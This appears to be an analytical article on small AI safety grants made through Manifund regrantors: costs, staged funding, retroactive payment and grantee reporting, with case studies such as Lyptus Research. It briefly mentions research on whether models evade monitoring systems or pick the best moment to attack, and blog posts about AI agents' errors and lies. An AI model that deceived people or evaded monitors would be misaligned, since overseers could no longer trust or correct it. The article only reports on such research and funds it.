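Paying for somebody's time costs more than a trip or a batch of tests. Becker's $32,000 career-change grant works out at nearly $11,000 a month. In January 2026 he made another grant, of $38,000, titled "General Career Support". Grants like these let people try out a new field before an employer will hire them. In the Manifund proposal *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect*, the grantee said he wanted to improve Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute developed, but also to test whether he was suited to the work and to build up a record in it.

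Software maintenance is a good fit for regranting because many people benefit from it and few have a reason to pay. The Manifund proposal *Inspect Evals* argues that people who write AI tests have too little incentive to check their code thoroughly or follow good engineering practice. The team had interviewed over a dozen researchers and engineers about what they needed, and had detailed feedback from eight staff at the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. The need was fairly well documented, although the evidence came from the applicants. Three regrantors jointly provided the $50,000. Two of them, Kidd and Nanda, joined Chen in providing $18,000 of bridge funding for TransformerLens, a library for studying the inside of language models.

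Media projects received about $231,000, or 12% of the total. These were the film, several video projects, a blogging fellowship, a journalism centre and a musical about AI safety. The film's main backer was Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research firm Arb Research, who gave $97,000. He vouched for the team's claim that its AI-assisted methods cost less than a tenth as much as traditional film production. If that is right, $100,000 would pay for much more film production than it usually does, though the same sum would also fund about fifteen median regrants.

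Grants to established organisations usually cover a small part of a larger budget. In March 2026, for example, four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which was raising money for public oversight of AI. Grants this small can't determine whether such an organisation survives, but they can show other donors that several people in the field think well of it.

### Why a small grant can be expensive

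A $500 grant goes through the same steps as a $200,000 one: an agreement, a review by the charity and a bank transfer. Manifund's 5% charge to donors brings in $25 on a $500 grant, about $325 on the median regrant and $10,000 on Neel Nanda's grant to Forethought. Since $25 seems too little to pay for a legal review, the large grants, or Manifund's other income, probably subsidise the small ones.

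Judging a project takes time however small the grant, which is a problem for bigger funders too. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grants of $5,000 to $50,000 as often hard for large institutions to evaluate cost-effectively. A grant officer who needs two days to understand an unfamiliar researcher's plan would rather spend them on a $1 million decision. The best argument for using regrantors to make small grants is that they can avoid much of this work when they already know the researcher. The argument is weaker when they don't. Becker estimates about seven hours per grant, which would be a lot of time to spend on a $900 trip.

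The work involved in making a grant depends on its legal complexity as well as its size. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants until it closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its managers wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally complex, because they went to individuals or companies or supported work close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the charity that hosted the fund. Over time he found that he was considering only grants the charity could easily handle. A platform with quick payments for individuals avoids some of these problems, but its lawyers still have to review unusual cases.

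Applicants pay as well, in time. Suppose that an application takes h hours, that an hour of the applicant's time is worth w dollars, and that a share p of applications succeed. For a grant of G dollars, the time that applicants spend for each grant awarded, as a share of its value, is

h × w / (p × G)

If each application takes ten hours, an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour and one application in four succeeds, applicants spend 40 hours, worth $2,000, for every grant awarded. That is 40% of a $5,000 grant but 4% of a $50,000 one. These three inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the real success rate could be much higher or lower.

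A shorter form can make small grants much cheaper for applicants. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025*, the announcement of Scott Alexander's grants programme, estimated that its form would take 15 to 30 minutes. At half an hour per application, with the other assumptions unchanged, the cost falls to $100 per grant, which is 2% of a $5,000 grant and 0.2% of a $50,000 grant.

Even with a short form, an applicant still has to plan the project, and a funder who asks for less information has to find it elsewhere or decide without it. BlueDot partly solves this by favouring people from its own courses and community, whose work it may already have seen, much like a regrantor who funds former students. A 15-minute form helps strangers less if the funder has no other way of judging them.

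Grantees who apply to several funders may fill in five slightly different forms with the same questions. The grantmaking.ai team wants to replace these forms with one public profile. In its 2026 round, applicants could import an existing Manifund proposal with one click. Unless other funders also accept the profile, it adds another form instead of saving time.

### Short contracts and applicants who ask for too little

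Researchers have to apply again each time a grant runs out. On the assumptions above, a researcher who raises $50,000 in ten grants of $5,000 spends 400 hours, or ten working weeks, applying, compared with 40 hours for a single grant. Each 40-hour application takes about 8% of the working time in a three-month contract, but 2% in a year-long one. A series of short grants gives funders more chances to stop, but it takes more of researchers' time and gives them more to worry about.

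Some applicants also ask for less than the work needs. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave two grants of $10,000 to Anthony Duong, the applicant who wanted to work on Inspect. Duong later reported working on the project for seven months instead of the two he had planned. If the $20,000 was his only income from the project, he earned less than $3,000 a month instead of $10,000. Donors got more work for their money, but a project that relies on people working for a third of the planned pay is hard to repeat, and it excludes anyone without savings.

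Part of Becker's strategy was to look for grants that were too small for other funders and for people who did not realise they should ask for money. BlueDot has sometimes approached people about work they were already doing and suggested that they apply. One advantage of seeking out projects this way is that funders can reach people who would not otherwise apply, however short the form.

A grant can also be too small to help someone with a full-time job, who can't safely resign for $5,000. An applicant who needs $30,000 to work for six months is better off setting that as the minimum, even if a smaller request looks more likely to succeed. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, similarly argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a new organisation's pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders don't make grants of that size.

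### Other programmes for small grants

Several other programmes make grants in the same range but have made different choices about size and speed. Each average in this table is the programme's total divided by its number of grants, except for Manifund's, which is the average per project.

| Programme | Size of grant | Average | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants, to November 2026 | up to $20,000 | $3,200 | about 5 days |
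| Leo Gao's microgrants, to July 2026 | $10,000 | $10,000 | no published figure |
| Manifund regrants, 2025 cycle | no fixed range | $22,500 | no published average |
| grantmaking.ai, paid by 5 August 2026 | $5,000 to $50,000 | $31,000 | 15 days planned |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026 | no fixed range | $43,000 | no published average |

BlueDot makes by far the most grants. According to *Rapid Grants*, BlueDot Impact had awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 grants by late November 2026, about four times as many as Manifund's regrantors had listed in three years. Some of BlueDot's grants were for biosecurity. The application takes about 15 minutes, and the grantee receives a single lump sum after any required checks. The first 77 grants averaged roughly $650. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and later to $20,000, partly because it thought some of its best grants had paid for things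 other than compute.

BlueDot makes larger grants through separate programmes with slower procedures. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which take about 45 minutes to apply for and have averaged about $63,000. Grants for new projects and for media cover the same range, and BlueDot decides on them in about four weeks. Across all four programmes, rapid grants account for 92% of the grants and 36% of the money, a pattern similar to Manifund's. Separating rapid grants from larger ones makes sense because a mistake over a year's salary matters much more than one over $500 of compute.

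Gao, the AI researcher who funds his own grants, offers a fixed $10,000 per grant. He takes applications at any time and wants unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. According to Manifund's *Find funding fast*, he asked for help with the logistics, sent over a draft and launched the programme the same day. A fixed sum avoids arguments over budgets, but it is too much for someone who needs a plane ticket and too little for someone who needs a year's pay. It works best for projects that can use almost any sum, such as a few weeks of exploratory research.

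grantmaking.ai describes its grants as small, but they have been larger than most regrants. Manifund's record of payments for the $1 million round shows 18 grants worth $557,800 by 5 August 2026, with a median of $26,000. Another eight offers worth $239,650 were still pending. None of the 26 was for less than $10,000, although the range started at $5,000, and seven were for the maximum of $50,000. Possibly few people asked for less, or the reviewers preferred projects that could use more. Either way, the round has done little for people who need a few thousand dollars.

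The round was fast, as promised, compared with funders who take months to decide. Manifund set a priority deadline of 13 July on *grantmaking.ai*, the page for the round, and said it would make final decisions by 28 July. The first payment went out about four days after the deadline, but some grantees waited longer. For instance, a $50,000 offer for work on DNA synthesis safety was still pending eight days after it was announced on grantmaking.ai.

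The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure. The average grant was about $43,000, nearly twice the average per project in Manifund's 2025 cycle. Its managers were mostly experts who made grants part-time, as regrantors do. The manager who explained the closure thought that small grants benefit greatly from focused, dedicated staff who can get through applications and coordinate payments. He also doubted that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep views about what the field needs. Regranting platforms try to address both concerns by leaving judgement to part-time experts and handling the paperwork themselves, but the experts still have to get through the applications.

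EA Funds chose a full-time team for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. The fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and few to be above $300,000. It has not yet promised any response times because it does not want to publish figures it may not meet. Up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money is going mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new programme that uses the S-Process and expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in that round. Lightcone Commons plans a round about every three months, which is too slow for someone who needs money next week, but it may suit researchers who now need more than $5,000 at a time and want to stop applying for small grants.

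## Releasing money in stages

Funders who pay for a whole project upfront have to decide when they know least about it. Staged funding lets them pay for part of the work, look at the results and then decide whether to pay for more. They can do this in four ways, and Manifund's regrantors use some much more than others.

| Form | What releases the next payment | Who loses if the work fails | Use on Manifund |
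|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone instalments | The grantee reaches a target set in the contract | The funder, up to the missed target | No clear public case |
| Small version first | Someone offers more than the minimum | The funder, for the part already paid | Built into every proposal |
| Successive grants | The funder makes a new decision | The funder, for the grants already made | The usual way to continue support |
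| Payment after delivery | The grantee finishes the work | The grantee, or an investor who covered the costs | A few cases |

Grantees have a stronger claim to later payments under milestone instalments than under successive grants, though the two can look alike from outside. Suppose a contract promises $60,000 in three equal parts, with the second due when the grantee releases a dataset and the third when the grantee publishes a paper. A grantee who releases the dataset can demand the second $20,000. With successive grants, the grantee would have to ask again, and the funder could refuse simply because it had given the money to others.

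### What the grant agreement allows

Manifund's standard grant agreement has no schedule of instalments or list of targets. A copy from August 2026 names one project and a start date, and the grant runs until the project is complete. Three clauses still give Manifund some control over money that it hasn't paid or that the grantee hasn't spent.

Clause 5.2 makes the grant a maximum sum. Under clause 5.1(c), the charity can withhold or suspend payment, or ask for money back, if it reasonably considers that the grantee has not made satisfactory progress. In that case it can reclaim at most the unspent balance. Under clause 2.3, the grantee must also return any money left over when the project ends.

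For example, suppose a researcher receives $30,000, spends $18,000 on salary and computing, and makes no progress. The charity can ask for at most the remaining $12,000. But if $5,000 of that spending went on something outside the project, the charity could act under clause 5.1(a), which covers misuse and isn't limited to the unspent money. A researcher who fails honestly therefore loses at most the rest of the grant, which matters to people who could not repay salary they have already spent.

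The power to withhold money is weak in practice, because Manifund normally makes an approved grant available all at once. Once the grantee has withdrawn and spent it, nothing is left to withhold or reclaim if progress is slow. The agreement also doesn't define satisfactory progress. Clause 5.1(c) is useful if a grantee abandons a project halfway, but it doesn't require regular decisions about whether to continue.

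### How often regrantors come back

Manifund's list of the 146 regrants in the 2025 cycle includes 11 cases in which a regrantor paid the same project more than once. In seven of them, all the payments fell in a single calendar month, which left little time to learn from the first. Only four regrantors paid a project again in a later month. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who granted $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September for work on the testing software Inspect.

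The list makes follow-on support look rarer than it is, because grantees often post a new proposal for each round. One proposal on the list, for research on isolating knowledge about weapons of mass destruction inside language models, has "Phase 2" in its title. Other funders also make successive grants. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the researcher Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months.

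None of the 146 grant titles mentions a milestone or an instalment. The list doesn't show each grant's conditions, so some regrantors may have agreed targets privately, but the standard contract doesn't provide for them. Instalments tied to milestones are probably rare on Manifund. Most regrants are single payments, and regrantors who stage their support mostly do so by making successive grants.

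### Lyptus Research

The best-documented example of successive grants is Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney. Its founder, Sean Peters, had been a software engineer and team lead for 12 years. His first safety research, which was unpaid, used a method from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters applied the method to hacking and found that the time horizon was doubling about every five months. He called the work a rough research note, done mainly for his own learning.

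Joel Becker, who works at METR, then asked Peters to apply for a grant. Peters requested $32,000 to work on AI safety four days a week for three months, and Becker paid all of it in September 2025. On the project page, Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software Engineering*, Becker wrote that his colleagues were more excited about Peters than about any other independent person building directly on METR's work. He thought Peters was spending only about a day and a half a week on this research because of a lack of money.

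Peters had proposed to measure how much harmful work a model could do without a monitoring system noticing, but this proved too broad. After about six weeks with AI safety as his main focus, he asked for up to $41,000 more for two narrower projects. He would study whether models can recognise the best moment to attack, while a research engineer, Jack Payne, led a larger version of the hacking study. Around the same time, the team published an interim update, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), and asked its readers to suggest a security professional who could help with time estimates.

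This second request was well suited to staging. Manifund's *Evaluating Model Attack Selection and Offensive Cyber Horizons* lists three budget levels: about $11,300 to continue until the end of January, $26,700 until the end of February and $41,000 until the end of March. Becker could have paid for the first level and waited for results. Instead he funded all three, "on identical thesis to previous grant", and wished he could have given more the first time. Lyptus dates the grant to November 2025, while Manifund's list dates it to January 2026. Either way, Peters applied with about two months of funding left.

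The team published the hacking study in April 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that it used seven existing sets of tests and a new dataset of 291 tasks, and that ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about 3.2 hours. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the models could use up to two million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The team shelved the other project, on choosing when to attack.

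By then the money had run out. The two grants came to $73,000, while the final report put spending at about $70,000 on the hacking study and $20,000 on Peters's move into the field. The study's listed costs, however, add up to about $75,000, so the team overspent by between $17,000 and $22,000. Peters covered the gap himself. When Lyptus Research asked for bridge funding that April, the budget included $20,000 for pay he had missed between February and mid-April.

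The team requested $100,000 without offering a finished research plan. Half would employ three people for two months, and the rest would cover missed pay, computing, travel and a reserve. The team wanted time to register as an Australian charity and to prepare larger applications for each of its research programmes, which it thought would be worse if rushed.

Becker recommended the full amount, but complained that Peters was "continuing his streak of under-asking for funding". He regretted that Peters had needed to use his own money. He didn't want the team to waste time on fundraising, or to spend his own time on more rounds than necessary. He asked Peters to raise the maximum by at least $20,000, so that $100,000 would remain for new work after covering the missed pay. He wasn't comfortable with $500,000 yet, but thought discussions should start at that figure.

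He praised the study for its care and reasonable time estimates, but guessed that the latest models would solve nearly all of its tasks. He therefore wanted Lyptus to use much more AI labour and to create "dramatically harder cyber tasks". After talking to a colleague, he still put a very high value on harder tasks in general, but was less sure that Lyptus should concentrate on hacking, and wanted to leave that choice to the team's taste.

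Peters took the advice on money more readily than the advice on research. He agreed that the tasks would be too easy for models with larger token budgets, but said the team lacked the security expertise to build new ones. He preferred to compare AI agents with professional hackers in simulated attacks on real companies that had agreed to take part. He drafted two six-month budgets, one for $300,000 and one for $600,000, although the items in the larger one add up to only $560,000.

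Becker then gave another $50,000, the last of his budget, and contacted other funders on the team's behalf. His two payments in April came to $149,980, about half of the team's new, smaller budget. Altogether he had given Peters and Lyptus nearly $223,000 in about seven months.

Becker learned less from the stages than readers might expect from the number of grants. By his own account, he made the second grant for the same reasons as the first, and only the two payments in April 2026 followed a finished study that his colleagues could assess. His budget also arrived in parts. Manifund's record of his account shows $100,000 at the start of the 2025 programme, two additions of $50,000 and another $150,000 around the time of the last Lyptus grants. At least some of the staging therefore depended on when he had money, regardless of what he had learned about the project.

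### AI Digest and the Shallow Review

The timing of Becker's payments to AI Digest depended even less on results. AI Digest publishes interactive explanations of AI and runs the AI Village, in which several AI agents pursue open-ended goals together. Becker gave AI Digest $20,000 in July 2025, two payments of $10,000 each in October and $31,700 in December, a total of $71,700.

He said at the start that there was a decent chance he would give more later, but didn't say what that would depend on. In October he argued that other funders undervalued the Village because they saw it as public communication, while he saw it mainly as science. He admitted that it wasn't yet doing that science very well, because its sample was tiny and he didn't know how far to trust the way the agents were set up. The last payment was all that remained of his budget at the time.

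AI Digest was trying to raise between $800,000 and $2.3 million for the year, and Becker's four payments came to at most 9% of that. He could not have demanded much by threatening to stop paying. He asked the team to spend his money on the Village, but didn't make this a legal condition.

Two other regrantors made small payments and were open to giving more. Neel Nanda gave $5,000 as a gesture of support, and wanted to understand AI Digest's finances before giving a larger amount. Thomas Larsen gave $10,000 and thought there was a good chance he would give more. Neither had given more through Manifund by June 2026, so a grantee who receives a small first payment and a friendly comment should be careful about counting on a second payment.

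The *Shallow Review*, a survey of current AI safety research, is a clear example of funding a small version first. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to produce a basic 2024 edition, or up to about $17,000 for a fuller one with a polished report for policymakers. Richardson, a member of Manifund's staff, reports in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that Nanda and Ryan Kidd quickly covered the basic version, giving $9,000 between them. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff saw the proposal in a forum post by Austin Chen, and other donors gave $12,000. Manifund later credited Open Philanthropy with funding the rest, although by Richardson's figures the other donors gave more than twice as much as Open Philanthropy did.

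The extra money arrived before anyone could judge the basic version, so nobody used that version as a test. Leech announced on the project's Manifund page, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, that a private donor would fill the remaining gap. He asked people to stop sending money and said that work had started. The low minimum helped him start early and gave other donors a project to join.

The team published the review in December 2024 but never made the report for policymakers, which Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund. It put the surplus towards the 2025 edition instead. Under the August 2026 agreement, a grantee would probably need the charity's consent to do this, since clause 2.2 requires written approval for any substantive change to a project and clause 2.3 requires the return of unspent money. Manifund doesn't seem to have minded much, as Richardson counted the missing report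 as a small negative and looked forward to the next edition.

### When it pays to wait for a result

The value of staging depends on how much a funder can learn from the first part of the work. Take an invented project, with all sums in thousands of dollars. It costs 100, has a 30% chance of success and is worth 400 if it succeeds. Paying for everything at once gives an expected gain of

0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20

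Now suppose the funder first pays 20 for a pilot, and pays the other 80 only if the result is good. The pilot gives a good result for 80% of the projects that would succeed and for 20% of those that would fail. The chance of a good result is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from projects that would succeed, plus 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from projects that would fail, or 0.38 in all. The expected gain is

−20 + 0.24 × 400 − 0.38 × 80 = 45.6

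Releasing the money in stages adds 25.6 on average. The funder stops after the pilot in 62% of cases, which saves 49.6 when averaged over all cases. But in 6% of all cases the funder gives up on a project that would have succeeded, which loses 24 on the same average.

Staging is therefore worthwhile only if the delays and new applications cost less than $25,600. Lyptus budgeted $50,000 to employ three people for two months, so if such a team spent one month waiting for a decision instead of working, the delay would cost $25,000. The cost is lower if the team can do useful work while it waits.

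The gain also shrinks as the funder becomes more confident that the project will succeed. With the same costs and the same pilot, the gain is 64 − 128p, where p is the chance of success at the start. It reaches zero at p = 0.5, because the project would then have a 20% chance of success even after a bad result, and 20% of 400 just covers the remaining cost of 80. If p is any higher, the funder should carry on regardless of the pilot's result, and waiting for it only causes delay.

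Staging also stops being worthwhile if the pilot is too unreliable. With p back at 0.3, this happens when the share of would-be successful projects that get a bad pilot result rises from 20% to about 47%. Early results from research that takes years could easily be that misleading.

This supports Becker's complaint about Lyptus. By April 2026 he thought it almost totally obvious that the team deserved more money, and a funder that sure has little reason to release it two months at a time. A longer grant would have been better for both sides if he had had the budget for one. By the same calculation, the first $32,000 is easier to justify, because although Peters had published promising work, he had never worked with independent funding and had not held a full-time research role for a very long time.

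The sums above also leave out the cost of delay. The funder saves money by stopping weak projects, but much of the cost of delay falls on the grantee, as it did when Peters went short of pay. Funders can reduce that cost by making the next decision before the current grant runs out. The second Lyptus proposal came early enough for this, but the team had run out of money by the time of the third.

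### Evidence from venture capital and biomedical research

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, routinely stage their funding. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 companies that venture capitalists backed between 1961 and 1992. He found that investors checked more often on companies that were harder to monitor. The gaps between funding rounds were shorter in industries where companies had few physical assets and spent heavily on research. Companies that later went public had received more money, in more rounds, than those that went bankrupt or were bought.

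Gompers's results fit the idea that investors use each round to decide whether to keep funding a company. But he did not compare similar companies with and without staged funding, so the results can't show that staging made companies more successful. Successful companies may keep raising money for longer.

An independent AI safety researcher looks like the kind of recipient that Gompers's investors checked often. Such a researcher has almost no physical assets and does work that outsiders find hard to assess. But venture capitalists usually own shares, often sit on the board and can look at sales figures. A regrantor who gives $32,000 has no such rights, and a paper about monitoring AI systems has no market price. The regrantor therefore learns less from each check, though it may take just as much of the grantee's time.

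Research on scientists gives more support to long grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied biomedical researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder that appoints people for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Researchers whose appointments aren't renewed get two more years of reduced funding. By contrast, the main US government grants in the field usually last three to five years and pay for a specified project, and a researcher whose project fails will find it hard to get another grant.

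The study compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The economists weighted the two groups to make their earlier records similar, then compared how their output changed. They estimated that a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks.

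However, the institute did not pick people at random, and weighting can correct only for differences the economists could measure. A Hughes appointment also brings a lot of money and prestige, so the length of the funding may explain only part of the effect. And the institute appoints people who have already proved themselves, whereas most first-time applicants to Manifund have not.

The Hughes results therefore apply best to researchers whom a funder already trusts, and by the calculation above, waiting is also least valuable for them. A funder could sensibly give someone unknown a small first grant, then a much longer one if the work is good. Even the government grants in the study lasted far longer than the two or three months of funding that Lyptus received at a time. If three-to-five-year grants encourage cautious work, grants of a few months could do so even more, but nobody seems to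 have tested this in AI safety.

AI changes quickly, which is one argument against five-year grants. If Becker was right, the Lyptus tasks were already close to obsolete when the study came out, and a funder who had committed to five years of similar studies would have regretted it. But a long grant doesn't have to tie a researcher to one topic. Hughes investigators could change direction without asking for new money, and Peters had already dropped one unpromising plan on his own initiative.

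### Paying after the work is done

With retroactive funding, the funder pays only once there is work to judge. Manifund's regrantors rarely do this. Only one of the 146 grants has "Retroactive" in its title, a payment of about $1,000 that Kidd made in November 2025 for a poster at a workshop on AI governance. Other grants may be retroactive without saying so in their titles. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support* lists a $39,000 Manifund grant as mostly retroactive, but Longterm Wiki is a third-party database and the entry carries a warning that it needs attention.

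Someone still has to pay for the work while it is under way. Manifund's most elaborate way to arrange this is the impact certificate, a share in the credit for a project, which investors buy at the start and can sell to a donor later. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives the example of a research team that needs at least $5,000 to build a model that forecasts pandemics. One investor buys half of the certificates for $3,000 and others buy the rest, so the team gets $6,000. The model works, and three months later a foundation buys all the certificates for $18,000. The first investor receives $9,000, a profit of $6,000.

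An auction sets the starting price. Manifund accepts bids in order, starting with the highest valuation of the project, until it has sold all the certificates. Every successful bidder pays at the lowest successful valuation. Suppose investors offer $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. The first three buy all the certificates at a valuation of $6,000, and the fourth gets none. If the bids add up to less than the team's minimum, the project gets no funding.

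The final donor has an easier job than a regrantor, because recognising a success is easier than predicting one. But investors now have to make the prediction, and they need a reward for the risk. In the invented project above, they would pay 100 for a 30% chance of success, so to break even they would need to expect a success to sell for about 333. A donor who paid that price each time would spend as much on average as one who funded every such project in advance. The donor gains only if investors are better at choosing projects.

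Manifund's investors also have less incentive than ordinary investors to choose carefully. For legal reasons, they can only donate their profits to charity. They also have to trust that a donor will want to buy the certificates later, since nobody is obliged to.

A purchase agreement removes that uncertainty by fixing the buyer and the price in advance. Manifund gives the example of $10,000 for three long essays from a publication called *The New Critic*. It would also like donors to offer advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for something if someone produces it to an agreed standard. Both work well for things that are easy to specify, like essays or datasets, but much less well for exploratory research. If Becker had agreed to pay only for the project Peters first proposed, Peters would have received nothing, even though he produced a useful study of something else.

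People who are paid on delivery also need money to live on in the meantime, and a loan can cover the gap. Ink & Switch, the research lab that borrowed $400,000 through Manifund, said the loan would let its team concentrate on its work instead of constantly managing cash flow. But a borrower normally has to repay a loan even if the research fails, so borrowing is reasonable for an organisation with customers or a signed purchase agreement but dangerous for a researcher whose only likely income is the next grant.

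## Progress updates and final reports

Most information about what became of a regrant comes from what the grantee chooses to post. Manifund's contract lets the charity ask for reports but doesn't oblige grantees to publish them. Several of the largest projects have posted nothing on the site since they were funded.

### What grantees have to report

Clause 4.2 of Manifund's grant agreement (August 2026 version) requires the grantee to submit a progress report every six months and a final report at the end, but only "upon the Charity's request". The clause doesn't require the grantee to publish either one, so emailing them to the charity's staff is enough.

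Many small grants pay for less than six months of work, so the project ends before the first progress report is due. The final report is due when the grant period ends, which happens when someone marks the project as complete on the site. In Manifund's March 2026 version, the grantee did this, so if the grantee never closed the project, the final report would never be due. The August wording does not specify who marks the project as complete.

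The August version also added clause 4.3, which requires grantees to keep spending records and show them to the charity on reasonable request. This helps the charity check for misuse, but donors and later funders don't see the records. Clause 11 requires grantees to make funded research public, under whatever reasonable procedures the charity sets. That covers a finished paper, but when an experiment fails before there is anything to write up, other people will probably hear about it only if the researcher posts an update.

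Under the contract, a grantee who makes poor progress can lose at most the unspent money. Ignoring a request for a report, or submitting a seriously misleading one, breaks the agreement, and the charity could then ask for the whole grant back. If the charity asks for a report, the legally safest choice for a grantee whose project has failed is therefore to report the failure honestly.

grantmaking.ai's $1 million round has stricter terms. According to the round's page on Manifund, grantees commit to posting public updates every quarter, and to telling grantmaking.ai if they receive other funding during the round. The first payment went out in mid-July 2026, so the first update would have been due around mid-October. The page sets no format and no penalty for missing one. If these grantees also sign the standard agreement, the commitment may be hard for the charity to enforce, because clause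 15 replaces any earlier understanding between the charity and the grantee on the same subject.

Quarterly updates use up a larger share of a small grant than of a large one. If each update takes two hours and the grantee's time is worth $50 an hour, four updates a year cost $400, which is 8% of a $5,000 grant but 0.8% of a $50,000 one. Two reports a year, as in clause 4.2, would cost half as much.

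Neither schedule continues after the project ends, although research can take years to have any effect. In one round of ACX Grants, Astral Codex Ten warned applicants that Scott Alexander might send them a 15-to-30-minute form after one, three and five years. The forms would take grantees little time and could record results that appear after a project ends.

### What six large projects posted

For comparison with these rules, the table shows what six grantees had posted on their project pages by November or December 2026, with times counted from the regrantor's first offer. The six projects are from Manifund's list of the 20 that received the most money in its 2025 cycle. Together they received about $803,000, or 40% of the cycle's money.

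| Project | Regrants | Update from the grantee | Results | Spending | Changes of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | None | – | – | – |
| Lyptus Research, bridge funding | $150,000 | None | – | – | – |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | None | – | – | – |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | Progress update after about 6 months | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Asterisk blogging fellowship | $70,000 | None | – | – | – |
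| Attack selection and hacking study | $41,000 | Final report after about 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the six grantees posted an update, and only one gave a breakdown of spending. The two projects with updates received 15% of the sample's money. The four projects without updates had all passed the six-month point at which the charity could have asked for a report. The charity may have received reports privately.

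Six projects are far too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample, two out of six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 78%. They weren't chosen at random, and they are all large, whereas more than half of the regrants in the cycle were for less than $10,000. We can therefore infer almost nothing from them about how often people report on a travel grant. At least two more of the 20 largest projects, Lightcone Infrastructure and a theoretical project on how AI systems could model the world, have posted updates, so the total for the 20 is at least four.

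The table also omits work that grantees report elsewhere. AI Digest posted no update on Manifund, but staff members Tekofsky and Binksmith published at least six articles about the AI Village on a separate blog between August 2025 and February 2026. One described how AI agents designed an experiment on people and lost one of its conditions, and another covered errors and lies by the agents. A funder could learn a lot about the Village from these articles, but judging by their titles, they are about what the agents did rather than what the grants paid for.

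Similarly, Forethought's Manifund proposal, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, lists research that anyone can read. Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year. During its 2025 fundraising campaign, Apart Research promised its supporters a dedicated newsletter. A newsletter keeps existing donors informed, but a funder who finds the project page two years later may not know the newsletter exists.

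The date of a grant can also be a poor guide to when a report should appear. Asterisk, a magazine that covers AI among other subjects, asked for $40,000 to hire someone to run a ten-week blogging programme and $30,000 for stipends. About six months after the regrantors gave the money, Asterisk's Manifund account still held all $70,000, so the magazine had no spending from these grants to report, whether or not the programme had started. A public note saying so would have been useful, because Neel Nanda, who gave $60,000, had said he was open to giving more.

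### Reading three updates as a later funder

The most complete report in the sample is Sean Peters's account of his second grant, posted on the project's Manifund page. He named the published hacking study as the main result, along with the founding of Lyptus Research. He broke down the spending across both grants and said that the work had taken longer than planned. He wrote that the shelved study on choosing when to attack "did not eventuate into a finished product".

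A later funder learns from this that the study failed, but not why. Peters had warned in his proposal that he was still learning the statistics he needed, that several projects were competing for his attention, and that he had few people to challenge his ideas. Any of these could be the reason. If he ran out of time, another researcher could pick up where he stopped. If the statistics were the problem, the funder should look for someone with more training. If the method can't measure what it is supposed to, nobody should fund it again. Peters also didn't mention whether others could use the software he had already built to run the tests.

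He had explained his previous change of plan better. In his application for the second grant, where he had to justify doing something different, he wrote that his original project on evading monitoring systems had been too broad, and that it had been harder to design than expected because of complications in how attackers and monitors respond to each other. That explanation could help someone planning similar work. When Lyptus Research later applied for bridge funding, it wrote only "Attack selection work shelved" about the other abandoned study.

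Peters reported spending about $10,000 on the ten security professionals who took part in the study, or about $1,000 each, and some $15,000 on AI models, infrastructure and tools. The second proposal had budgeted $4,000 for specialists and $4,500 for operating expenses, so these costs came to almost three times the plan, though the first grant may have been meant to cover some of them. The figures are still a useful starting point for anyone budgeting a study with human experts.

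The acausal research project is harder to judge. It concerns how AI systems should act when they can't affect one another but may reason in similar ways, so that each one's choice is evidence about the others'. The team wanted to make AI systems better at this reasoning and persuade AI companies to adopt its methods. After about six months, Chi Nguyen, one of the team's three members, reported on the Manifund page that they had built a dataset to test how well language models reason about questions with no known answer, as in philosophy. They had also drafted 10 to 15 blog posts to introduce the field.

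Nguyen linked to the dataset and to results from testing models on it, so a funder could ask an expert to look at them. Her claims that it was the best such dataset the team knew of, and that people at Anthropic were very interested, are harder to check. She didn't say what had happened to the theoretical project the team had called active in its proposal, or to its plan to create training data for AI companies. A reader would have to compare the two texts to notice these omissions, and still couldn't tell whether the team had dropped the work or postponed it.

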